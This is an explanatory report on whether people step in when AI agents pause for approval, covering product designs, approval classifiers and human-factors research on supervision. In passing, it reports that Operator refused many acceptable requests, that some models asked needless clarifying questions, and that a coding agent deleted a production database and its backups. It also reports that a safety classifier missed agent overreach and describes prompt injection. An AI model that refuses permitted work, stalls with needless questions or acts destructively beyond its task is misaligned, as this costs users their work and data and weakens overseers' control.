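# Do People Step In When an AI Agent Stops? The Evidence on Handoffs from Automation to Humans

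## What a stop point is and what can happen after it

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for people. They can search websites, fill in forms, edit files, and write and run code. Many stop at certain points, such as a payment page, and leave the next step to the person who set the task. Engineers faced the question of whether people then take that step, and take it well, in aircraft, trains, cars and hospital equipment long before AI agents based on language models existed.

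In such a booking, a woman might ask an agent to find a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon, then go back to the document she is writing in another window. The agent compares fares, picks a flight, types in her name and stops at the payment page. Nothing changes in the window she is looking at, and she keeps writing.

The woman is fictional, but products on the market work this way. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a web agent that keeps working on a remote computer after the user has closed her own. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, such as before a booking or a payment. When Google's web agent reaches a sign-in page in a remote browser, the task "will stop until you take over and do it yourself", according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

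A user may well be working in another window when an agent stops. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily, and eleven of them switched to other work while an agent ran. They could not plan around the wait because they didn't know how long it would be. One said a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour", and missed the end of runs even while watching for it. Interviews with 12 people at one company cannot show how common this is, but they do show that even experienced users can lose track of a run.

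### The terms

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides with some independence what to do, and acts to reach a goal its user has set. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* gives nearly the same definition but adds the use of tools. Wang and colleagues ask how much work a system completes between one point of human involvement and the next, rather than classifying it as autonomous or non-autonomous.

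A *stop point* is a moment at which an automated system halts and leaves the next step to a person. At a *passive stop*, the system halts without an alert or question that presses for an answer. At an *approval prompt*, it names one action and asks the person to allow or refuse it. In the Lisbon booking, a payment page left open in a hidden tab would be a passive stop, while a box over the woman's document asking whether to pay this airline this sum would be an approval prompt. Many real designs fall in between, such as a small notice at the top of the browser. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* places security messages on a similar scale, from active ones that block the user's main task until she responds to passive ones that are "easily ignored".

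A *handoff* is the transfer of control from the system to the person. An agent can stop without anyone taking over, so a stop alone is not a handoff. The user can also start the transfer. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this: interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, and takeover, where the user takes direct control of the browser or of some steps in the work.

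The *handoff assumption* is the belief that a person will notice a stop, review the situation and act on it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines, asks providers of high-risk systems to make it possible for overseers to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, but overseers who can do so may not. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". They trace the phrase "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the person has to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the person has to authorise the consequential act. The user of an agent has to do both while trying to get her own work done.

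### Four ways the booking can go

In an *informed takeover*, the person notices the stop, understands the situation and decides on that basis. The woman opens the tab, sees that the flight lands on Tuesday but the conference opens on Monday, changes the date and pays. It would also be an informed takeover if she checked the details and then told the agent to resume or cancelled the trip.

In an *ignored stop*, the person does not respond or responds too late. The woman assumes the agent has finished, checks again in the evening and finds that the fare is gone. The design guide Shape of AI warns that a user who expects the AI to take over fully may return to a task "halted mid-way".

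*Unreviewed continuation* means that the person lets the system go on without examining what it did or proposes to do. A box appears, and the woman clicks "Allow" and returns to her paragraph. She has now paid for the Tuesday flight. An informed takeover that ended in approval can look the same, because the person clicks the same button, perhaps after the same few seconds. Nobody can distinguish the two from a log of clicks alone, which limits what can be learned from usage records.

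The last outcome is the *removed stop*, where the person changes the settings or equipment so that the stop no longer occurs. OpenAI lets users choose whether its agent asks before it visits each new website, asks only when an address seems unsafe, or never asks. It advises against the third setting, under which the agent still asks for confirmation before a payment. Google lets users permit its agent to sign in with their saved passwords, which removes the sign-in stop. Someone who removes a stop this way may lose very little, but the stop will also be missing when it would have caught a problem.

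### Four links

The handoff assumption holds only if the person notices that the system has stopped, understands the situation it has left, judges correctly what to do, and acts on that judgement. The woman must see that the tab is waiting, understand that the flight lands on Tuesday, conclude that it is the wrong flight, and change it before she pays. In an ignored stop, the person usually either doesn't notice the stop or doesn't act on their judgement. In unreviewed continuation, the person notices the stop and acts without understanding the situation or judging what to do. An informed takeover can still fail if the person understands the situation but misjudges what to do.

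Cranor's framework for security warnings follows a similar sequence. A warning must catch and hold the user's attention, and the user must understand it, know what to do about it, and apply that knowledge before any useful behaviour follows. Cranor treats the sequence as a checklist rather than a model of how people think, and notes that people skip some steps and repeat others.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a different list of what an overseer needs to be effective: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The list has no separate entry for noticing that the agent has stopped, which is where a passive stop seems most likely to fail. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had this problem. A subagent (a helper working under a main agent) could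 wait for permission to run a command and get "stuck silently in the background", according to a reply on the company's user forum. Version 3.17 changed the list of agents to show which ones are blocked.

Suppose now that each link holds nine times in ten. The chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561,

or about 66%. Roughly one stop in three goes wrong, although no single link looks weak. To bring the whole chain up to 90%, each link would have to hold about 97.4% of the time. (The nine in ten is an illustration, not a measurement.)

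This multiplication assumes that the links fail independently, which may not be true. If each link succeeds at 90% of all stops, the overall success rate can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 90% if the links all fail at the same stops, such as those that come when the person is exhausted, and 60% if no two links fail at the same stop. The 66% figure is exact regardless of dependence only if each 90% is the success rate among people who have already got through the earlier links.

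Adding prompts to strengthen the first link may weaken the second and third over time. Cranor cautions that frequent, insistent warnings about minor hazards may lead users to ignore those warnings and similar ones about severe hazards. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem among users of agents, who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

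### Situations that wait and situations that do not

If an agent stops before overwriting a spreadsheet and its user goes to lunch without responding, the spreadsheet is unchanged when she returns, and the task is delayed by an hour.

A driver at speed has little time to step in. In the simulator experiment of *Highly automated driving*, drivers had eight seconds to regain control after a *takeover request*, a signal from an automated vehicle that the driver must resume control. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 220 metres in that time. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes *silent failures*, errors that the system does not signal and that the driver must detect unaided. A silent failure is not a stop point in the sense above, because the car keeps driving and the person must both notice the problem and respond to it. The paper gives as an example the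 2016 Tesla crash, in which the automation failed to identify a truck and the driver died. Wang and colleagues report that his hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes during which the system was engaged.

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) turns the difference into a design rule: a decision that can wait should stay quietly with the task until the user returns, while a time-sensitive one warrants a stronger signal. Separating software from vehicles is not enough to apply the rule, because software tasks can be time-sensitive too. The Lisbon booking is mostly stable, but fares rise. An agent that halts halfway through moving a live database leaves customers with an incomplete one. Software can also act faster than anyone can respond. One coding agent in the collection of Wang and colleagues deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine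 seconds. A stop would have protected the data only if it came before the deletion, and people could then have taken as long as they wanted to decide what to do.

All this limits how far findings from one field apply to another. A driving experiment measures responses in seconds and treats a late one as a failure, but the same delay is harmless when a file edit is paused. Ignoring a stop on a motorway can kill someone, whereas ignoring a paused deletion is safe and the danger lies in approving it quickly without checking. An alarm that gets a driver's hands back on the wheel might hurry people using a file manager into approving the wrong thing. Findings about attention and understanding probably transfer better than response times, though even there the person at a desk can usually reread the screen and the driver cannot.

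### What a stop protects when nobody answers

Some stops protect people even if no one acts. While the booking agent waits at the payment page, no money leaves the account. The woman may miss her conference, but she will not pay for a flight she did not want. Automated cars can make a similar kind of stop. In the simulator study *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the car gave 30 seconds of warnings to a driver who might have been asleep in a reclined seat, and then stopped. Standing still on a busy road has its own dangers, but the car is no longer moving at speed.

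Other stops protect only if someone reviews the work. When a coding agent finishes and hands back its work, it has already made its changes, and stopping doesn't correct them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied this kind of handoff with 36 participants, whose agent returned work that was correct, visibly failing or silently flawed. A silent flaw stays in the work unless a person finds it.

An approval prompt blocks an action until someone answers it, so the action won't go ahead if the user never comes back. But the prompt gives no protection if the user approves the action without reading it.

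Much therefore depends on the *default on no response*, which is what the system does if nobody answers, such as waiting, cancelling or continuing. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a support agent whose customer has two active orders and has mentioned cancelling one. The agent can send a human a short question with set options and a default that applies when the time window closes. If the human is away, the default alone determines whether the stop protects the customer. Pimcore's *Interactive Input*, the documentation for a business software product, describes a pause that by default comes after 50 tool calls or five minutes of processing, when the software shows the prompt "Continue or stop?" In an unattended task, the software answers the prompt automatically and the agent continues, up to a set budget.

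Most studies concern stops that come with a prompt, such as a takeover request in a driving simulator or an agent's request for approval. Few concern passive stops, where the agent halts without prompting the user, even though *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calls the pauses of existing agents "passive and reactive". One likely reason is that prompted stops are easier to study in a laboratory, where experimenters can time the response from the prompt and the participant is normally sitting in front of the screen. When an agent stops silently in a tab behind someone's document, there is no prompt to time from and the user may not be looking. Results on prompts therefore probably overstate how often people notice a passive stop. They may also overstate how often people let an agent continue without reviewing its work, since a passive stop has no "Allow" button to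 press.

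## How AI agents are designed to hand control back

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains why Operator, a web agent released in January 2025, stops before some actions. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. A user could undo eight within minutes. The other five, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date, were harder to undo or possibly severe. Stopping before such an action delays the task, but the lost time is usually easier to make up than the action is to reverse.

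That reasoning also depends on what the person does at the halt. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that the user catches the error when the agent asks, H the harm, and c the cost of interrupting her. An approval prompt that someone answers is worth its cost when

p × q × H > c.

If the chance of an error (p) is 5% and the user catches every error, interrupting her is worthwhile only when the harm from an error (H) is more than 20 times the burden of the interruption. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers who saw a dangerous command caught it 13.6% of the time. At that rate, the harm has to be more than about 147 times the burden. The two percentages come from different settings, so this is only an illustration. In their documents, builders mostly discuss p and H, and say little about the chance that the user catches the error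 (q).

### The agent cannot go on

Agents sometimes stop because they lack something only the user has. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a takeover mode for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs). Operator prompted the user to take control of its remote browser and took no screenshots of what the user entered before handing control back.

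OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and has since withdrawn that too. After a user took over, ChatGPT agent tried to resume where it had left off. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, it might have to re-establish the run or prompt the user again, so a user could do their part correctly and still have to come back.

ChatGPT Work's current cloud browser shows the user a secure sign-in form and a preview of the page it belongs to. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing before she sees it. The browser keeps her signed in for later tasks until the session expires, so signing in once prevents several later stops. If the agent gets stuck in some other way, it prompts her to take over on her phone or computer. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the reviewer received such prompts but sometimes couldn't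 take over because the interface had frozen.

OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser gives no time limit for a pause and does not explain what happens to an abandoned task. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that the earlier product could in some cases proceed automatically when it sought feedback and the user gave none.

Zhou and colleagues tried benchmark tasks in nine agent systems and found that most ran the whole sequence without asking for confirmation. Some could pause, but only when they lacked something they needed to proceed, such as a password or payment details. An agent can make a mistake long before it reaches such a pause. In the Lisbon booking, the agent chooses the wrong flight many steps before it stops at the payment page to ask for a card number, and that request doesn't prompt anyone to check the date.

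Approval mechanisms look more common in Wang, Li and Tian's (2026) *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, which found that 15 of 21 production systems let users approve individual operations as of April 2026. Their sample included coding tools, which often ask before running a command. Zhou and colleagues were looking for something narrower, a pause in which the agent checks whether its work so far is right, and an agent can ask permission for every purchase without doing that.

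### The agent asks permission for one action

Before sending an email, OpenAI's Operator would tell the user that it had drafted the message and ask whether to send it, leaving the draft on the screen. OpenAI tested the model on 607 tasks involving risky actions, and it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91% for Operator's successor, and 100% for financial transactions.

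OpenAI credited confirmations with cutting the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. But its system card reports only how often the model asked for confirmation and includes no test of how often users caught an error when asked. The 90% figure appears to assume that users correct the mistake whenever the model asks.

Mistral's agent, Work, offers three buttons, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. "Continue" approves the action once, "Always allow" approves that function for the rest of the session, and "Decline" cancels the action, after which the agent skips the step or asks how to proceed. Mistral tells users to check the recipients and content before they continue, and warns that the stop button may not work on an action already under way.

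Beneath such buttons there is usually some form of interrupt and resume. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, sets out one version:

1. The model proposes a tool call, meaning a request to run a piece of software, such as one that deletes temporary files.
2. A handler checks whether the developer has exempted that tool from approval, or whether the user has already chosen to trust it in this session. If so, the tool runs.
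3. Otherwise the handler raises an interrupt before anything runs. The agent halts and returns an identifier and a description of the call.
4. The developer's application shows the description to a person, perhaps on a web page or in a Slack message. A session manager can save the agent's state, so that the program need not keep running while it waits.
5. The person answers, and the application restarts the agent with the answer and the identifier.
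6. A "yes" runs the tool. By default, an answer that the handler does not recognise as approval cancels the call.

The fourth step depends most on a person responding. The toolkit can produce a clear question and save everything needed to resume, but whether anyone sees the question depends on the surrounding application. The handler's listed settings include no time limit, so if nobody answers, the files stay in place and the task stays suspended until the application intervenes.

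Developers can also change how much effort approval takes. One setting makes the user type "confirm" instead of "y". Another lets the user type "t" to approve the call, after which the agent no longer stops for approval to use that tool.

### The agent stops because the person has left

In OpenAI's watch mode, Operator paused on sensitive sites such as email when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after returning. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent had entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account.

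This design is rare in treating the user's absence as likely and making the agent wait for her. But it can only detect activity, so a user who scrolls now and then while thinking about something else would keep the agent running, and one who sits still and reads carefully might stop it.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it said it might revisit watch mode. The help page for its current cloud browser, which keeps working after the user leaves, does not describe such a mode. So on sensitive sites, the published design has moved from continuous supervision towards separate requests for confirmation, which users have to notice even when they are away.

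Operator could also pause when a separate monitoring model flagged a possible prompt injection, an instruction an attacker plants in a web page or email to hijack an agent. Willison (2025) reproduced a screenshot of one such pause, which showed a large box with a request to review a potential risk and two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Mark safe and resume". The flagged text was a harmless sentence the user had typed into a meme generator.

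In OpenAI's tests, the monitor caught 99% of 77 attempted injections and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. If those false alarms were independent, about one in ten 30-screen tasks would trigger at least one. Catching attacks is worth that many false alarms, but because of them, many of the people who see the box will be right to click "Mark safe and resume".

### A second model gives the permission

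Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs commands or changes files, while in bypass mode it does not ask. Auto mode falls between the two and leaves most approvals to a classifier, a second model that decides which actions to allow or block.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

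Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of *overreach*, in which an agent's action goes beyond its task. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. The 17% figure is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

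When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, it sends the refusal back to the agent, which normally looks for a safer route or asks the user rather than stopping. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it reaches either limit while running without an interface for asking the user, it ends the process. The designers made this default explicit because they knew nobody would be there to respond.

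At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce twenty mistaken blocks, so a return to manual approval more likely means that the agent keeps attempting things the classifier rejects. The design therefore returns control to the user when she most needs to understand the situation. She may have been away for hours by then, and the first thing she sees could be a request to approve a command whose history she has not followed.

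Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless users or administrators had fixed another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the same would apply in most Claude apps on those plans from the following week. It argued partly that people were not reviewing much anyway, since users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

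OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, recommends starting with a mode in which the agent asks the user before it crosses the boundary of its workspace. Users can switch on a mode that sends those requests to an automatic reviewer without changing the boundary, or one that gives the agent full access without approval.

These modes make one of Wang, Li and Tian's conclusions out of date. They wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and took this as evidence that human participation was indispensable. Auto mode still has fixed rules and a human fallback, but a model now judges most of the individual actions that the rules don't settle.

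### Plans and questions

An agent can also ask for approval before it starts work. Claude Code can present a plan, which shows the user where the task is heading while it is still easy to change direction. Users turn down plans far more often than single commands. If the user never reads the plan, the work doesn't begin. Mistral's Work instead starts immediately and displays its steps as it goes, so the user has to watch the list and press the stop button if something looks wrong.

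Work asks users clarifying questions, such as which of two projects they mean, and continues when they select an answer. Mistral advises users to see these questions as a feature rather than friction, which is easier when the agent needs the answer.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied AI models that ask users questions the context already answers. They gave small open models a one-line task and a workspace with three items. When told to ship the draft addressed to Sam, a model would often ask which draft the user meant, even though only one was addressed to Sam. Four of the five models they studied in depth asked needlessly on 82–93% of clear requests, and the fifth on about 36%.

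Those rates are weak evidence about agents in general. The researchers needed models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted, so they excluded those that always or never asked. The models were also much smaller than the ones behind commercial agents. The finding about why models asked needlessly may apply more widely. Four of the models asked even though their internal activity showed that they had registered the request as clear. Adding an instruction to the prompt increased the burden on a simulated overseer instead of reducing it.

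A related fault was in the software around the models. Three models asked again for information the user had already given them, at rates of 45–67%. The problem disappeared once the software showed each model its own previous question. An agent that resumes with the user's answer but without the question may stop again to ask for the same thing.

### The agent declines

A refusal leaves the user with a message and usually no pending action, so the task stays undone by default unless the user does it herself or rephrases the request. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some tasks outright, including banking transactions and stock purchases, and it refused 94% of a set of high-risk tasks that OpenAI had generated. But Operator also refused many acceptable requests. On a standard test of such requests, it avoided unnecessary refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

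Auto mode has a similar category of actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending secrets outside the user's systems. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, which at least requires a deliberate step.

The companies' published rules for model conduct also favour stopping over acting alone. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model to express disagreement by raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining. It acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and encourages the model to find a way to ask its question and keep working productively in the meantime. But it says a pause is most likely to be worth the time just before a destructive action. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec calls for an agreed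 scope of autonomy that includes when the assistant must pause for approval, along with a shutdown timer or another mechanism that makes it stop.

These rules cover when the model should hand over. The handover works only if someone reads the concern, decides whether it is justified, and replies with an instruction or an authorisation. The passages imply this work but don't make it anyone's duty. The constitution's closest thing to a default for when nobody replies is its advice to keep working in the meantime, which helps only if the model has other work that doesn't depend on the answer.

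### The agent finishes

When a task ends, the user sees a result and perhaps a record of the agent's steps. OpenAI tells users of its cloud browser to check the result and its sources before relying on it. Mistral gives users a checklist, but the agent does not wait for them to complete it. The checklist covers whether the agent followed its displayed steps and used the expected tools, whether the facts match the source, and whether the user has read in full anything meant for other people.

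At this last stop, coding teams often have the agent submit a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that stays separate from the main code until someone merges it. Anthropic describes agents at Nuro, a company that uses auto mode, which work overnight and return pull requests by morning. If nobody looks at the changes, they normally stay unmerged.

Auto mode allows edits to files in the user's own project folder without running them through the classifier, on the grounds that people can review them through version control, the system that records each change to the code. Someone who checks that record can easily find and reverse a bad edit.

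## What theory predicts about people who supervise automation

When an agent stops for a password, a permission or a review, its designers count on a person being ready to take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself makes people less ready to take over. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators watch machinery that normally runs itself.

She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore handle the unusual and difficult cases, with less practice than before. A practised operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, but one who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot repeatedly, without knowing whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged it. Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, because people most easily recall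 what they use often.

Operators who supervise automation also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. Operators who have to take over from automation at once must act on what they can learn in the first moments. They usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. The most successful automated systems, which seldom need an operator to step in, may therefore require the most spending on training.

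Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and earlier studies and ran no experiment. The operators she described had also run their plants by hand before the automation arrived. She reported a concern that the systems of her day depended on those manual skills, which later generations of operators would not have. Many users of AI agents resemble those later operators. Someone who asks an agent for code in a language she has never learned can't repair that code, even though she has lost no skill.

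The problem is worst in processes that someone must stabilize within seconds or minutes. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and an agent that halts before a payment does something similar. The woman booking her trip to Lisbon has all evening to work out which flight the agent chose, and on Bainbridge's account she will need some of that time because she did not choose it herself.

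### Losing track of the task

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) gives the usual three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Perceiving and understanding match the first two links of a handoff. Projection adds the consequence, which in the flight example is that the woman will miss Monday's opening session if she flies on Tuesday. People lose this awareness when they have so much to do that tasks compete for their attention, or so little that they become bored. Mitchell and colleagues expect people to lose it too when they stop doing a task and start watching an agent do it. They call this the "out-of-the-loop" problem, a term from a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris.

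*Vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something rare, can fail within a single sitting. Citing Mackworth's 1950 studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Giving the operator something to do may not help. Plants made operators keep a log of readings, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and they could come to click "Allow" just as inattentively. The half-hour limit best fits someone watching for a silent failure as an agent's steps scroll past. It fits less well when a person answers a prompt every few minutes, because each prompt breaks up the watching.

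*Complacency* depends more on the system's record than on how long a person has been watching it. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor poorly once the automation had worked acceptably for a long time. A good record can mislead even someone who reasons carefully from it. If one action in 500 is harmful, a user has about an 82% chance of seeing 100 harmless ones in a row, and she cannot tell from that run whether the danger is small or absent.

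Bainbridge concluded that an alarm would have to monitor the system, which left open who would notice when the alarm failed. She also warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators. False alarms are another problem. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a security system that shows the guard the feed from whichever camera detects the most movement. During a windstorm, it repeatedly shows him trees in the car park.

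When real danger is rare, most alarms are false, even if the detector is accurate. OpenAI's monitor for Operator wrongly flagged about one ordinary screen in 300. Suppose one screen in 30,000 contained a real attack and the monitor caught every one. The user would see about 100 false alarms for each true one. After a few dozen, she could reasonably expect the next to be false and would have little reason to look at it closely.

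### When reading a prompt pays

Anyone could use that guess about the next alarm, consciously or not, to help decide whether a prompt is worth reading. The rule for deciding is the designer's inequality, p × q × H > c, except that c is now the time the user spends reading.

Take a prompt with a 1-in-500 chance of a bad action, a user who would spot half of the bad ones, and 20 seconds of reading. If a bad action would cost her an hour of repairs, the expected gain from reading is

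1/500 × 0.5 × 3,600 seconds = 3.6 seconds.

Reading would take her 20 seconds and save her an expected 3.6 seconds, so she is better off skipping it. If the bad action would set her back an eight-hour day, reading would save an expected 28.8 seconds and be worthwhile. Reading breaks even at a loss of about five and a half hours.

On this view, a user who clicks "Allow" without reading may be neither tired nor careless. The 2026 book *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that shallow code review is rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) offers some experimental support. People who did a task with the help of an AI system's predictions overrelied on them less often when a larger bonus depended on the right answer,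 and more often when the system's explanations were harder to understand. The researchers concluded that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". Their participants were judging an AI's advice, though, not letting it act.

Under the same rule, people who are poor at detecting problems have less reason to read. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's paid testers, the expected gain from reading in the eight-hour case drops from 28.8 seconds to about 7.8, which is less than the time reading takes. A user who can't understand shell commands is right that reading them does her little good, even though the commands are just as dangerous.

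She must also decide whether to read a prompt before she knows what it contains. Suppose one prompt in ten guards against an eight-hour loss, the rest guard against a one-hour loss, and all of them look alike. The average gain from reading is then about 6.1 seconds, so she does best to skip them all, including the ones worth reading. If a label marked the serious prompts, she could read those and skip the rest for as long as the label stayed reliable.

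Judging each action separately can understate the value of checking, because later steps may build on an early mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula for this. Let a be the share of actions that run without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β the extent to which errors spread. The expected cost per action is

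T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the optimal policy is to review everything when the expected harm per action (h) exceeds the review cost (c), and nothing when it doesn't. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be optimal. In the book's example, h is a third of c, and the optimal policy is to review about a fifth of the agent's actions. The book presents this as a conceptual model and does not estimate it from data. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error, since it includes no harm from reviewed actions.

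### When someone else bears the loss

The analysis so far assumes that a user who skips a prompt bears any resulting loss herself. If the loss falls on customers or colleagues, she may weigh the time spent reading against only her own share. In the eight-hour example, reading is worthwhile for her only if she bears at least 69% of the loss. An employee who would bear a tenth of it can expect to save herself less than three seconds by reading for 20 seconds, even though reading would still be worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted.

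Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, found a different mismatch in computer security. He argued that users were rational to ignore experts' advice to choose strong passwords and heed warnings about website certificates, because following it burdened them far more than the attacks it was meant to prevent. If he is right, more reading isn't always better, even when skipping a warning occasionally leads to a loss. The employee's case is worse because the people she puts at risk did not choose to save her the effort.

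*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that people should focus on consequential changes that are hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the one who delegated the task. By the rule above, a self-interested user has the least reason to read prompts about actions that affect other people. But people care about others and about their reputations, so her share of the loss may be larger than her repair bill. An employer can raise it further by rewarding careful review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest removing targets for sheer output and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval. This separation removes a motive to approve, but the reviewer still needs some reason to read the prompts if she has no stake in the work.

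### How many agents one person can run

People who run several agents at once face another limit, which robotics researchers have tried to calculate. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that travels in the direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. That is a passive stop. The robot's *neglect time* (NT) is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The *interaction time* (IT) is how long the person needs to get it going properly again. While she deals with one robot, the others can run alone, so the number she can manage, or *fan-out* (FO), is

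FO = NT/IT + 1.

If an agent runs alone for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person could apparently keep ten such agents busy (45/5 + 1 = 10).

That assumes she turns to each agent the moment it stops. Cummings and Mitchell added the waiting time (WT), which includes time in a queue behind other machines and time before the operator realises that a machine needs her:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

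If each agent waits 15 minutes before she notices, the result is 45/(5 + 15) + 1 = 3.25, so she can run three agents. Halving the five minutes of attention, perhaps with a better summary, would raise the figure only to about 3.6, while halving the wait would raise it to 4.6. On these numbers, an alert she notices sooner would help more than a report she can read faster.

Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits with 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers and nine with piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences, in two 30-minute sessions. Problems the operator hadn't noticed waited 263.7 seconds on average, while those queuing behind another drone waited 35 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting in the model reduced the number of drones it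 predicted one person could handle by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of decision support.

The 36% fall came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators whose computer instead suggested schedule changes did poorly. They spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones. But only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warned against generalising from so few. They meant the formula as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many machines a particular person could control.

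Even that limit may be too high. Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because the user must choose which one to help and then work out its situation. They thought this second step was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the original model ignores false alarms. Every needless question from an agent takes up the user's attention without moving the work forward.

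But the extended formula may be too strict for software that can wait safely. It counts waiting as if it used up the operator's time, which makes sense when a drone may be flying into danger, but an idle coding agent needs none of her attention. In the example, each agent takes five minutes of her time in every 65, so she would have enough attention to run 13, if it were acceptable for each to stand idle for a quarter of an hour per cycle. The number she can run therefore depends on how much the delay matters, as well as on how quickly she notices that an agent has stopped.

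### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues take Bainbridge's argument further. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who supervise agents for long periods lose the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. Their position paper reports no new experiment.

The paper's evidence mostly concerns people who use AI for their work, and much less often people who oversee agents. It includes an observational study of skill loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies, a review of students who rely on AI dialogue systems, and recordings of brain activity that showed weaker connectivity while people wrote essays with a language model. Weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show lasting damage. The closest evidence comes from a study of experienced developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers took an agent's plan as a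 reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study documents shortcuts, which the value-of-checking rule would also predict, but not a decline in what the developers could do if they tried. The paper's remaining evidence on agents includes several personal accounts of boredom and lost concentration.

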